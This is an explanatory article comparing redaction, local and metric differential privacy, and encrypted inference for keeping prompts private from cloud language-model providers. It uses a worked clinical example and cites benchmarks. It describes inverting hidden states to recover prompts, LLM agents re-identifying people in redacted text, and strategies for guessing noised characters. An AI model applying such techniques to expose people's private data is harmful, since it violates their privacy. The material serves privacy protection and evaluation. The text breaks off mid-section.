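# Keeping prompts private from a cloud language model: secure computation and local differential privacy compared with redaction

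## What the provider of a cloud model sees, and what a user may want to hide

When a clinic asks a large language model in the cloud to summarise a patient's history, or a law firm asks one to review a draft contract, the company that runs the model (the provider) receives the document in readable form. The usual protection is redaction, in which software on the user's side finds names, account numbers and similar details and deletes, masks or replaces them before the text is sent. Two other kinds of method are local differential privacy, which randomises the text on the user's device under a rule that limits how much the result can reveal, and cryptographic inference, which lets the provider's server run the model on data that the server cannot read.

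The encryption that browsers and apps already use protects a prompt from eavesdroppers on the connection, but not from the provider, which decrypts whatever arrives. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight protective techniques, assumes network encryption and places the remaining risk with the provider, which may log a prompt, train on it or have to produce it under a subpoena.

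### From prompt to answer

A request to a cloud model normally arrives as plain text. The server splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 entries in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B). It then uses a lookup table to turn each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so the prompt becomes a matrix with one row per token.

That matrix passes through a stack of similar layers, often dozens of them. Each layer has two parts. In attention, every token's row draws on the rows of other tokens. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, set out the arithmetic: the layer multiplies its input by three matrices of trained weights to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

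Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each token is to each other token, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The feed-forward part then works on each row separately. It multiplies the row by a weight matrix, passes every number through a curve such as GELU, and multiplies by a second matrix. After each part the layer adds the result to what came in and rescales the row, a step known as layer normalisation.

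After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the server samples one token. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The server caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

Most of this computation is addition and multiplication. The exceptions, the non-linear steps, are softmax, GELU and the division by a standard deviation in layer normalisation. On an ordinary server, they take little time compared with the large matrix multiplications. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), an audit of 62 systems, describes multiplication by the model's weights as adding comparatively little overhead under encryption. Multiplying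 two matrices that both depend on the user's text, as in QKᵀ, adds more, and the non-linear steps account for most of the overhead.

In a standard deployment, the provider can read everything from the prompt to the answer. Tokens convert directly back to text, and anyone with the embedding table can match an embedding to its token. The provider can also read the answer because its own machine picks each token. Only the hidden states in between, the rows of numbers that each layer passes to the next, look unreadable.

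Hidden states do not conceal a prompt from a party that has the model's weights. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in an ordinary text-generating transformer different prompts lead, with probability one, to different hidden states. For any two prompts, the distance between their final hidden states is a very smooth function of the model's weights, and a function of that kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume. The distance is not zero everywhere, because it is possible to construct weights that give the two prompts different states. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of giving them the same state, and training by gradient descent does not change this.

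Even with such a theorem, the states could be too close together to tell apart in practice, so the same team compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same state. They also built an attack. Because the hidden state at one position depends only on the tokens up to that position, an attacker who has recovered the beginning of a prompt can try candidates for the next token until the hidden state matches. On the small model GPT-2, the attack exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds on average. It was also exact on compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with ten-token prompts, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

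Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. Most errors were in common function words. The search almost perfectly recovered content words, the category that includes names and diagnoses. The tests used short prompts and mostly small models, and the computation grows with prompt length, but the provider has the weights and hidden states the attack needs.

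This matters for split inference, where the user's device runs the first few layers and sends only the hidden states onward. Agyemang and colleagues score it at zero leaked tokens in their benchmark, but note that the figure describes what the device transmits, not the effective privacy. If the host knows the weights of the layers that ran on the device, the hidden states are the user's text in a different encoding.

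### What stays in the logs

A provider may also store a prompt after processing it. By default, OpenAI logs use of its programming interface (API) to monitor for abuse. These logs may contain prompts and responses, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety concern requires it. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. The cache may also remain on the machines that ran the request for up to 24 hours, as encrypted key and value tensors.

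Anthropic's terms are changing. Under its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Under its *API and data retention*, as it stood in November 2026, the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and related models, which require 30 days of retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that this requirement exists because some misuse shows up only across many requests, and that eligible customers can temporarily return to zero retention. Anthropic can keep content flagged by its automated safety systems for up to two years, whatever the customer has arranged.

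OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different plan for the same problem, in which automated checks run across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls or under encryption keys that only the customer holds.

Consumer chatbots have looser data policies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) covers 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers, all of whom train their models on people's chats. Stored chats can also be disclosed in litigation, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026).

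The server processes the prompt as readable text while the model runs. Even the strictest zero-retention contract applies only after the answer is sent, and the user has to trust the provider's account of what happens to the text then.

### An example note

Suppose a clinic wants a model to draft a letter to a patient's employer and work out the patient's new pay. The patient and town are invented.

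> Joan Hebden, record number 5830217, seen 14 March 2026. Harbour pilot in Marsby, salary £68,400. Diagnosis: stiff-person syndrome. Needs to halve her working hours.

The name and the record number are direct identifiers because each belongs to one person and is enough on its own to identify her. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) lists medical record numbers, phone numbers and home addresses as direct identifiers.

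Her occupation, her town and the date of the visit are indirect identifiers, details that don't name a person but can single one out when combined. Pilán and colleagues cite estimates that gender, birth date and postal code are enough to identify 63% to 87% of the US population. According to *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023), indirect identifiers make up 63% of the annotated tokens in the benchmark's 1,268 court cases, while direct identifiers such as names make up 4.4%.

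Some indirect identifiers reveal more about who a person is than others, and *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on this difference. Living in Rhode Island narrows the search more than living in California, and a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to find than a 50-year-old male one. The benchmark counts a person as re-identified when fewer than five people are likely to share the details that remain, in line with a British standard for health data.

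Joan Hebden has little anonymity by that measure. Stiff-person syndrome, a neurological disorder, affects one or two people in a million. If Marsby has 20,000 inhabitants, the expected number of cases there is about 0.03, so her town and diagnosis point to her even without her name.

The diagnosis and the salary are also secret in themselves. Pilán and colleagues distinguish identity disclosure, where a reader links the document to a person, from attribute disclosure, where a reader learns something confidential about people without linking anyone to a document. A user may want to prevent either. Some secrets, such as a password in a configuration file or unpublished source code, are not about a person.

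| Detail | Kind | Does the task need the true value? |
|---|---|---|
| Joan Hebden | direct identifier | No, a stand-in will do |
| 5830217 | direct identifier | No |
| 14 March 2026 | indirect identifier | Only in the finished letter |
| Harbour pilot | indirect identifier | Yes, the advice depends on the job |
| Marsby | indirect identifier | No |
| £68,400 | secret content | Yes, for the sum |
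| Stiff-person syndrome | secret content and indirect identifier | Yes, for the advice |

European data protection law makes a similar distinction. Krčo and colleagues explain that it treats a text as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly. A note with "Patient 1" in place of the name is only pseudonymous, and the law still applies to it.

### What to settle before choosing a method

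The protection a user needs depends on whom the user fears. Agyemang and colleagues assume a provider that is curious but does not single out any particular customer. This is similar to what cryptographers call a semi-honest party, which follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. A malicious party may also depart from the procedure, for instance by returning altered numbers to see how the user's device reacts. Where a method divides the work among several servers, they may also collude and pool what they hold. Das and colleagues find that most systems for private inference assume semi-honest parties, and that some are fast because they use a helper server that must not collude with the others. Two systems with the same running time can therefore offer different protection.

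The provider also wants to keep the model's weights, a commercial asset, from the user. This is called model privacy, while input privacy means keeping the prompt from the provider. If model privacy did not matter, the simplest solution would be to run the model on the user's own machine, as is often the case for small tasks with open models. Lim and colleagues name two obstacles to this: companies may not release their weights, and many users lack the hardware.

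Users tend to think about hiding the prompt and forget that the answer can also reveal private information. The letter to the employer, for example, would repeat the diagnosis, and the server would generate that letter token by token. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict standard that only the user can read the prompt and the answer. Some designs don't meet this standard. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) criticises hybrid designs that process the prompt inside a protected zone of the server but generate the reply outside that zone, where the provider can read it.

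The task also affects what a user can hide. A model can write a letter with a placeholder for the name, but it cannot halve a salary without the figure. Redaction does little harm to the answer when placeholders can replace every sensitive detail. The hard cases are details such as a diagnosis, which the user wants to hide but the model needs for the task.

Finally, the choice of method depends on whether the provider will cooperate. With a plain text interface, the user controls only the words that go in. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) studies this setting, in which the user alters the prompt and the server answers the altered version. Redaction and randomisation of text can both work there without the provider knowing. Encrypted inference requires the provider to run different software. Lim and colleagues note that existing encrypted designs also assume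 the user's device does the tokenising and embedding, so the device must hold that part of the model.

### Remove, randomise or encrypt

Redaction keeps a sensitive value out of the request if the software finds it, but does not protect values the software misses. Agyemang and colleagues equate the guarantee with the detector's recall, the share of sensitive items it finds, so a detector with 95% recall on email addresses lets one address in twenty through. Redaction also does not limit what a reader can work out from the remaining words. With her name removed, a note about a harbour pilot in Marsby with stiff-person syndrome still describes only one woman.

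Noising randomly replaces characters, words or embeddings under a rule that limits how much more likely any output is under one input than under another. The number ε sets this limit. The guarantee needs no detector and holds whatever the provider already knows. The provider can still guess the original text, and the guesses can be good when the limit is loose. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* describes attacks in which the server has a language model such as BERT or GPT-4 fill the original words back in. The noise also affects the model's answer, so if £68,400 leaves the clinic as some other figure, the new salary will be wrong.

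Encryption keeps the true values, such as a salary or a diagnosis, but makes them unreadable to the server, which computes either on ciphertexts or, together with another party, on random-looking shares of each number. It protects everything in the prompt, so nobody has to decide which words are sensitive. The protection holds as long as the parties behave as the method assumes and, where several servers share the work, don't collude. Das and colleagues mention that the length of the text, the number of tokens and the volume of traffic still leak. Encryption also adds computing time and communication. Enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a server, avoid most of that overhead but require the user to trust the chip.

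The literature uses some of the same terms for redaction and noising. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* uses "text sanitization" to mean masking, while papers on differential privacy use it to mean replacing words at random. Krčo and colleagues likewise test both maskers and word-level perturbation under the name "anonymization". Readers therefore have to check whether a method looks for sensitive passages, which makes it redaction, or draws replacements at random under a privacy parameter, which makes it noising.

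## Redacting a prompt and restoring the answer

To redact a prompt, software on the user's side replaces each sensitive passage with a stand-in and records the pair in a table, which stays with the user. It then sends the altered prompt to the cloud model. When the answer comes back, the software uses the table to replace any stand-ins with the originals.

### Finding the sensitive passages

The simplest detectors are regular expressions, patterns that describe the form of a string. An email address, for example, is some characters, an @ sign and a domain. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes a set for American résumés that shows how narrow a good pattern has to be. The postcode pattern matches "TN 38103" but replaces only the digits, so the state stays readable. The birth-date pattern replaces a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so employment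 dates stay in the text.

Names have no fixed format. Software can search for the name of the person whose record is open, but a record usually mentions other people too. The usual tool for finding their names is a named-entity recogniser, a small model trained on text in which people have marked names, places, organisations and dates. It uses the context around each word, so it can detect names that weren't in its training data. Presidio, an open-source Microsoft toolkit and a common baseline in redaction tests, combines a recogniser with pattern matching and checksum tests.

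A language model can also detect the sensitive text. The user describes in words what counts as sensitive, which suits secrets that fit no standard category, such as the terms of a negotiation. But a cloud model would receive the unredacted text, so the redacting model has to run on the user's own hardware or with a party the user already trusts. For most users, that means a small model.

### Choosing a stand-in

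The simplest way to redact a prompt is to delete the sensitive text or replace all of it with the same mask. With identical masks, the model cannot tell whether two masks cover one person or two. Typed, numbered placeholders keep that information. In Yashwant and colleagues' scheme, "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" both become PERSON_1, and the referee at the bottom of the résumé becomes PERSON_3. However, the scheme compares whole strings, so "Andre" becomes PERSON_2, and the model has to guess that PERSON_1 and PERSON_2 are the same man.

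A pseudonym is an invented value of the same type as the identifier it replaces. For example, Joan Hebden becomes Ruth Calder throughout the text. The sentences still read naturally, and a real name that the detector missed is hard to tell from the invented ones around it. Placeholders don't hide missed names this way, because they mark where each identifier was. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes an engine for clinical notes that uses pseudonyms and also shifts each patient's dates. Shifting them all by the same amount preserves the number of days between appointments. However, the model may base its answer on the invented details, for example by recommending a specialist near a town where the patient does not live.

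Restoring the originals relies on a text search, which can miss a placeholder the model has altered. If the model rewrites PERSON_1 as "the patient", nothing needs restoring, but if it writes "Person 1", the search finds no match and "Person 1" stays in the letter, where a human reader will probably notice it. Errors with pseudonyms are harder to notice. If the model shortens the pseudonym "Ruth Calder" to "Ms Calder" and the table holds only the full name, the letter goes out with the wrong surname.

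Anyone who obtains the table can undo the redaction. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) recommends keeping it in an isolated vault, with stricter controls than those on the redacted data. Choosing fresh stand-ins for each conversation also helps, since a provider that sees the same pseudonym across conversations can link one patient's requests.

### The example note after redaction

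With placeholders for the name, the record number, the date and the town, the clinic's note reads:

> PERSON_1, record number ID_1, seen DATE_1. Harbour pilot in PLACE_1, salary £68,400. Diagnosis: stiff-person syndrome. Needs to halve her working hours.

The model can draft a letter about PERSON_1, seen on DATE_1, with a new salary of £34,200, and the clinic's software then replaces the placeholders with the real name and date. The letter is as good as it would have been without redaction.

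The provider still learns that a woman who works as a harbour pilot, at a stated salary, has a rare disease. Suppose the country has 60 million people, of whom 1,000 are harbour pilots. At one or two cases per million, the expected number of harbour pilots with the syndrome is 0.001 to 0.002, so Joan is almost certainly the only one, and removing her town did little to hide her identity. The provider also knows which customer sent the note, so if the clinic's account has an address in Marsby, it knows the town too.

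### Delay and effect on the answer

Redaction works with a chat window, an API or any other service that accepts text, and the user can read exactly what will be sent. If the software redacts the prompt before calling the model, the user's own application logs also hold only the redacted text.

Yashwant and colleagues measured the delay on 100 synthetic résumés of about 520 characters each. Each résumé had nine personal values to remove and six business terms, such as skills and employers, to keep. The researchers compared four designs, all of which also searched for the résumé owner's name.

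| Design | Personal values caught | Business terms kept | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Recogniser alone for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The language model call that follows took a median of 9,120 ms, so even the slowest design adds only about 0.4% to the wait. The team estimates that the fastest of the three designs with a recogniser would take about 135 ms on a text ten times as long. Redacting with a language model takes far more computation.

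Redaction leaves most of the prompt unchanged and has little effect on simple tasks. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, trained classifiers on original texts and tested them on redacted ones. One task was to predict whether a case at the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation, from documents averaging 86 private items. The best classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86 on the originals, 0.86 with typed placeholders and 0.84 with the same mask for every item. Two other classifiers lost at most 0.03. However, a verdict seldom depends on the applicant's name, and these results do not carry over to writing or advice. Yashwant and colleagues did not test whether placeholders change the quality of a language model's output.

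### Identifiers that the detector misses

Anyone who reads the outgoing text can see a missed identifier, but a good average detection rate can hide the failure. The patterns-only design caught eight of the nine values in each résumé but missed the referee's name every time, so all 100 résumés leaked a name. Clinical notes have the same problem. In the 1,381 notes of *SHIELD* (2026), dates make up 34.7% of the identifiers and patients' names only 10.1%, so a detector that missed half of the patients' names and nothing else would still catch 95% of the identifiers.

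The other three designs scored perfectly, but the test was easy. The résumés share one layout and draw on ten first names, ten surnames and five referees. The harmless terms survived partly because the team had listed words that the recogniser must not treat as people, after the recogniser mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. The team expects all four designs to miss some items in real text.

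Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, ran Presidio on 1,000 tutoring sessions in which invented identifiers replaced the real ones. Presidio found 75% to 78% of the invented identifiers, depending on the recogniser. In examples that the team modelled on its failures, Presidio catches "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia", and "Hi Alex" only when a comma follows. Two large language models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, found 73% to 76% but flagged far less harmless text.

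Detectors do best on the kind of text they trained on. Saha and colleagues' detectors found about 94% of the identifiers in German emails and up to 96% of the entities in legal documents, after training on large sets of each. They did worse on clinical notes, for which they had little training data. A detector can miss far more when it is used on text from a different collection. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a model trained on one collection of clinical notes found 39% of the names in another, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

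Unusual spelling and languages other than English also cause redaction tools to miss identifiers. Krčo and colleagues generated texts about synthetic people that included identifying details, redacted the texts with various tools, and had GPT-4.1 try to recover the details. After redaction with Presidio, 41% of the people were still identifiable when the identifiers had a standard form, compared with 77% when the same kinds of identifier appeared in slang, odd formats or partly masked form. In a smaller set of texts with standard identifiers, Presidio left 48% of people identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. When GPT-4.1 did the redaction, about 25% were still identifiable in each language.

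The broadest comparison of detectors comes from Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, who labelled 200 documents by hand, from tax forms and discharge summaries to server logs. About half are real documents that the team filled with plausible details. The labels separate mandatory items, such as an API key, which are unsafe to share anywhere, from contextual items, whose sensitivity depends on the situation. The main score is roughly

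R = mandatory items covered / (all mandatory items + penalties)

where the penalties are for masking harmless text and for masking only part of a contextual item. A tool that covers eight of ten mandatory items and masks four harmless passages scores 8/14, or 0.57. A low score can therefore mean missed items, excessive masking or both.

Among the 35 models tested, large general-purpose models did best, at 0.71. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, scored 0.58, as did the best of the other small recognisers. The best small language model specialised for extraction reached 0.45. On a subset of 48 documents used to compare the models with people, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, the open model Qwen3.5 0.80, the majority choices of human participants 0.77 and Privacy Filter 0.64. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters, however, and an organisation with the hardware to run it could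 often use it for the whole task instead of a cloud model.

People also disagree about what needs hiding. The 85 participants masked 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless passages alone, but they masked only 47.7% of the contextual items. Some masked almost all of these and others hardly any. No detector can decide for the user whether, for instance, a job title needs hiding.

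### Details that still single a person out

Redacted text can seem clean until someone uses the clues left in it to work out what is missing. In Krčo and colleagues' test with identifiers in standard form, the tools removed most names, numbers and addresses, and the remaining risk came mainly from indirect identifiers such as occupation, state and date of birth. Averaged over all the tools, 44% of the people were still identifiable after redaction. When the text only implied the details, redaction reduced the share of identifiable people just from 32% to 28%. The benchmark includes only people who were easy to single out to begin with, so these rates apply to that group.

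Language models can infer personal details from ordinary writing, which used to take a skilled reader. *SPARC* (2026) traces the recent work on this to a 2024 study by Staab and colleagues, who showed on 520 real Reddit profiles that models can do it without having memorised anything about the users. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a follow-up by Staab's group found 66.3% of such attributes could still be inferred after a recogniser had masked the text.

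Oh and colleagues ran a stricter test on 144 court judgments. A recogniser trained on such documents masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the indirect ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the masked judgments and tried to fill in facts about each person, such as age, nationality, occupation and relationships. It still recovered about two-thirds of them. The measure weighs every fact equally, so a person's sex counts as much as their name, and recovering two-thirds of the facts does not mean identifying two-thirds of the people.

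Redaction can protect other people in a document less well than its main subject. Oh and colleagues also tested a method in which one language model guesses a person's attributes and another rewrites the text until the guesses fail. With Claude Sonnet as the rewriter, the method protected 47% of the facts about the applicant in each case, but only 36% of the facts about everyone in the document. A clinic that considers only the patient when redacting may leave facts about a husband or a colleague exposed.

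Some studies go beyond inferring facts about people and identify them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published, to specific published works. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, report that AI agents could also trace some redacted conversations with AI systems to individuals. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used synthetic interviews based on real people with public profiles. They masked names and other entities in a sample that models with web search could already identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of it. Selecting the sample this way partly explains the high figure. When they replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy halved, which suggests that pseudonyms should cover jobs and places as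 well as names.

A provider has little reason to run such a search on its customers, but stored prompts can reach other people through a breach or a court order. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) lists occupation, geography, family relationships and medical history as details in clinical notes that can reveal sensitive facts after the explicit identifiers are removed.

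Secrets that are not about identity leak in the same way. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) broke 514 texts into 8,053 facts that a reader could infer and marked which facts violated any of 187 confidentiality policies. Most of the texts were emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. A model received a text with its policy and redacted it, and GPT-4.1-mini judged which facts a reader could still infer. The redacting model either masked words and phrases or rewrote the text, once or twice. Each cell below gives the percentage of sensitive facts removed, then the percentage of other facts kept, both rounded to the nearest whole number.

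| Redacting model | Masking | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% / 80% | 72% / 49% | 77% / 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% / 78% | 60% / 69% | 69% / 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% / 73% | 64% / 59% | 76% / 44% |

Across all eleven models, masking removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, and a larger model did not help. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, removed more than GPT-5. These percentages may be slightly too low. The emails are public, so the judging model may have been trained on them and counted facts it had memorized as still present in the redacted text.

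Chats are harder to redact than documents because the software has to redact each message before later ones arrive. When Jeon and colleagues gave a small model texts piece by piece, it removed 55.2% of the sensitive facts, compared with 64.1% when given the whole text.

### Tasks that need the hidden value

Rewriting removes more secrets than masking does, but it also removes information the model needs. In Jeon and colleagues' test, the rewriting that removed the most secrets, 80.9%, kept only 37.6% of the harmless facts. Rewriting can also introduce errors. In texts that GPT-4.1 rewrote, 3.4% of the facts had no basis in the original.

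Cruder tools can make a task impossible by accident. Zhou and colleagues examined 4,648 tutoring messages redacted by a system based on Presidio, and judged that 65% of them contained redactions of text that was not personal. The system had mistaken sums for course numbers, phone numbers and licence numbers. One message probably read "9351 / 7 = 1335.8571", and the system had replaced the decimals with a label for a US driver's licence. A tutor model that receives such a transcript cannot check the student's arithmetic. In the team's own test, Presidio raised 3,386 false alarms for dates, in a collection with only a handful of real ones.

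If redaction removes a detail the model needs, the answer may be vague or wrong, or the model may ask for the missing detail. Sometimes the user can work around this. If the clinic sends AMOUNT_1 in place of £68,400, the model can write that the new salary is half of AMOUNT_1, and the clinic's software can calculate the figure. The diagnosis is harder to replace. The clinic could describe it as a neurological disorder that causes stiffness and spasms, and would get general advice about working hours. To get advice specific to the disorder, the clinic would have to name it, which would reveal the diagnosis to the provider.

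## Randomising text before it is sent

Noising is a compromise for details that the model needs, such as the diagnosis. The provider receives usable text but cannot be sure which parts the clinic wrote. Basic noising treats every word the same way, whether it is a diagnosis or "the".

### Local differential privacy

The idea comes from randomised response, a survey method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to get honest answers to embarrassing questions. In a simple version, each person gives the true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer with probability 25%. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is "yes", but it is still evidence, because people whose true answer is "yes" are three times as likely to say "yes" as people whose true answer is "no".

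Local differential privacy (LDP) sets a limit on that factor. A random procedure M satisfies ε-LDP if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

In the survey the factor is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the input. An output can be at most 2.7 times as likely under one input as under another at ε = 1, 245 times at ε = 5.5, and about 22,000 times at ε = 10. The method is called "local" because the user does the randomising, and so does not have to trust whoever collects the result.

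Suppose the provider already thinks a patient is ten times as likely to have epilepsy as stiff-person syndrome. If the procedure protects the diagnosis at ε = 1, no output can raise those odds above about 27 to 1 or lower them below about 3.7 to 1. Local differential privacy only limits how far the odds move, so a provider that was nearly certain of the diagnosis beforehand stays nearly certain.

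### Metric differential privacy

Applying LDP to whole words destroys the text unless ε is large. For example, suppose a procedure keeps a word with some probability and otherwise replaces it with a random other entry from a vocabulary of 128,000. At ε = 5.5, it keeps the word about 0.2% of the time, and keeping it half the time requires an ε of nearly 12. This is because LDP requires that any word can turn into any other, and unrelated words vastly outnumber similar ones.

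Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, borrowed a weaker definition from research on location data. A phone can report a random point near its true position, so that an observer cannot tell two houses on a street apart but can tell London from Sydney. For text, a word's embedding serves as its position, and words with similar meanings lie close together. Metric differential privacy makes the limit depend on the distance d between the two inputs:

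Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

With ε = 1, the factor is at most 7.4 for two words at distance 2 and about 3,000 for two words at distance 8. If any two different words are at distance 1, the formula becomes ordinary LDP.

The provider can therefore learn roughly what a word means. It may be quite sure that the note is about a neurological disorder without being able to tell which one. The protection that a given ε provides also depends on the embedding model. If one model places all words twice as far apart as another, the same ε gives weaker protection, because every exponent doubles. Feyisetan and colleagues accordingly do not claim differential privacy in the classical sense.

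### Post-processing, composition and units

Nothing the provider does to the noised text can loosen the limit, as long as the provider has no other access to the original. This property, known as post-processing, also covers the model's answer, which the server computes from the noised text alone. The provider may still be able to reconstruct the original, but its best guess can be no more accurate than ε allows, and a large ε can allow a very accurate guess.

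Composition is the rule that the ε values of separate noised outputs add up. If software noises each character at ε = 5.5, the total is 33 for a six-letter word and 5,500 for a prompt of 1,000 characters. Sending the same text twice with fresh noise doubles the total, because the provider can compare the two versions. Many chat programs resend the whole conversation with every message, so a program that noises text should store the noised version and resend that, which adds nothing to the total.

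The total ε matters because the pieces of a text are related. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, repeat an example from the differential privacy literature in which ten people live together and either all or none are susceptible to a disease. Suppose each gives a randomised answer under the 75% rule. Each answer has an ε of 1.1, but all ten are about the same fact, so the majority answer is right about 92% of the time. Letters in a word and words in a sentence also predict one another, so a sentence can remain readable even when the ε per letter is small.

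A stated ε therefore means little without its unit, the thing that x stands for in the definition. *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2021) applies ε to a token, which may be a character, part of a word, a word or a short run of words. Other methods add noise to the embedding of a whole sentence, or protect a whole document, so that ε limits how well the provider can tell it from any other document. Batan Arachchige and colleagues warn that the same ε for characters and for words does not mean the same amount of noise. Researchers usually compare methods by how often an attack succeeds rather than by ε.

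### Randomised response on characters

Batan Arachchige and colleagues apply Warner's method to each character separately. There are 94 printable characters in the basic set that computers use for English, not counting the space. The software keeps a character with probability

e^ε / (93 + e^ε)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93, all equally likely. Each of those has probability 1 / (93 + e^ε), so the ratio between the two cases is exactly e^ε, as LDP allows. Spaces stay where they are, and the provider can see the length of every word.

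The cloud model then receives the garbled text with an instruction to correct it before doing the task. The method relies on common words being easier to restore than rare ones. In the team's example, the model restores "cbrr/MpondenXe" to "correspondence", since few other words fit, but when the surname "Harlan" is garbled to "W_rlan", it guesses "Halld".

The team recommends ε = 5.5 with the model GPT-4o mini. Since e^5.5 is about 245, each character stays unchanged with probability 245/338, or about 0.72. The patient's surname in the clinic's note, Hebden, has six letters, so the whole name stays unchanged with probability 0.72⁶, about 14%. On average, between one and two of its letters change. The total ε for the surname is 6 × 5.5 = 33, so the formal limit is a factor of e^33, about 2 × 10¹⁴.

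The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε, for a word of six random characters. There are 94⁶ such words, about 690 billion. The last column gives the highest chance of a correct guess that the total ε alone would permit if all these words were equally likely beforehand.

| ε per character | Character survives | Whole word survives | Total ε | Chance of a correct guess that the total ε permits |
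|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 1 in 1.9 billion | 6 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 4 | 37% | 0.3% | 24 | 3.7% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 14% | 33 | 99.7% |
| 7 | 92% | 61% | 42 | over 99.9% |

For a random string such as a password, the provider's best guess is the string it received, so the "whole word survives" column gives the provider's chance of guessing correctly. At ε = 5.5 that chance is 14%, while the formal limit allows 99.7%, so the limit is not a useful prediction of how often a guess succeeds here.

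The factor of 2 × 10¹⁴ does matter, however, when the provider has already narrowed the word down to a few candidates. Suppose it knows that the patient is called either Hebden or Taylor, names that differ in all six positions. If four letters of "Hebden" survive and the other two match neither name, the noised word is 245⁴ (about 3.6 billion) times as likely to have come from Hebden as from Taylor. A provider with a list of the clinic's patients could usually identify her. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge this, but regard it as a different threat because it depends on outside data.

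Most attackers fall somewhere between these cases. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, derive the best strategy for guessing an original token x from a noised token y and the noised text c around it. The attacker should choose the x that maximises

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) · Pr(c | x, y)

The per-token ε limits only Pr(y | x), which the attacker can calculate because the method is public. Pr(x) reflects how common the word is, and the last factor reflects how well it fits its surroundings. A provider with a good language model can estimate both.

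Adding fresh noise each time the same text is sent also helps the attacker. If the clinic sends "Hebden" three times at ε = 5.5, with new noise each time, the provider can take the most common character in each position, guessing if all three differ. This raises its chance of getting all six letters right from 14% to about 43%, even if it knows nothing about surnames.

The name in the clinic's note would probably arrive damaged, and the model could not be sure of repairing it. The diagnosis consists of common English words, which the model could often restore, but so could the provider. The team assumes that sensitive words are mostly rare ones, such as names and phone numbers, and does not claim to cover every use. A provider that knows what pilots earn could still estimate the salary, but the model would often have no correct figure to halve, because "68,400" is six characters long and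 arrives intact only 14% of the time.

### Noise on a word's embedding

Feyisetan and colleagues noise words instead of characters, in four steps:

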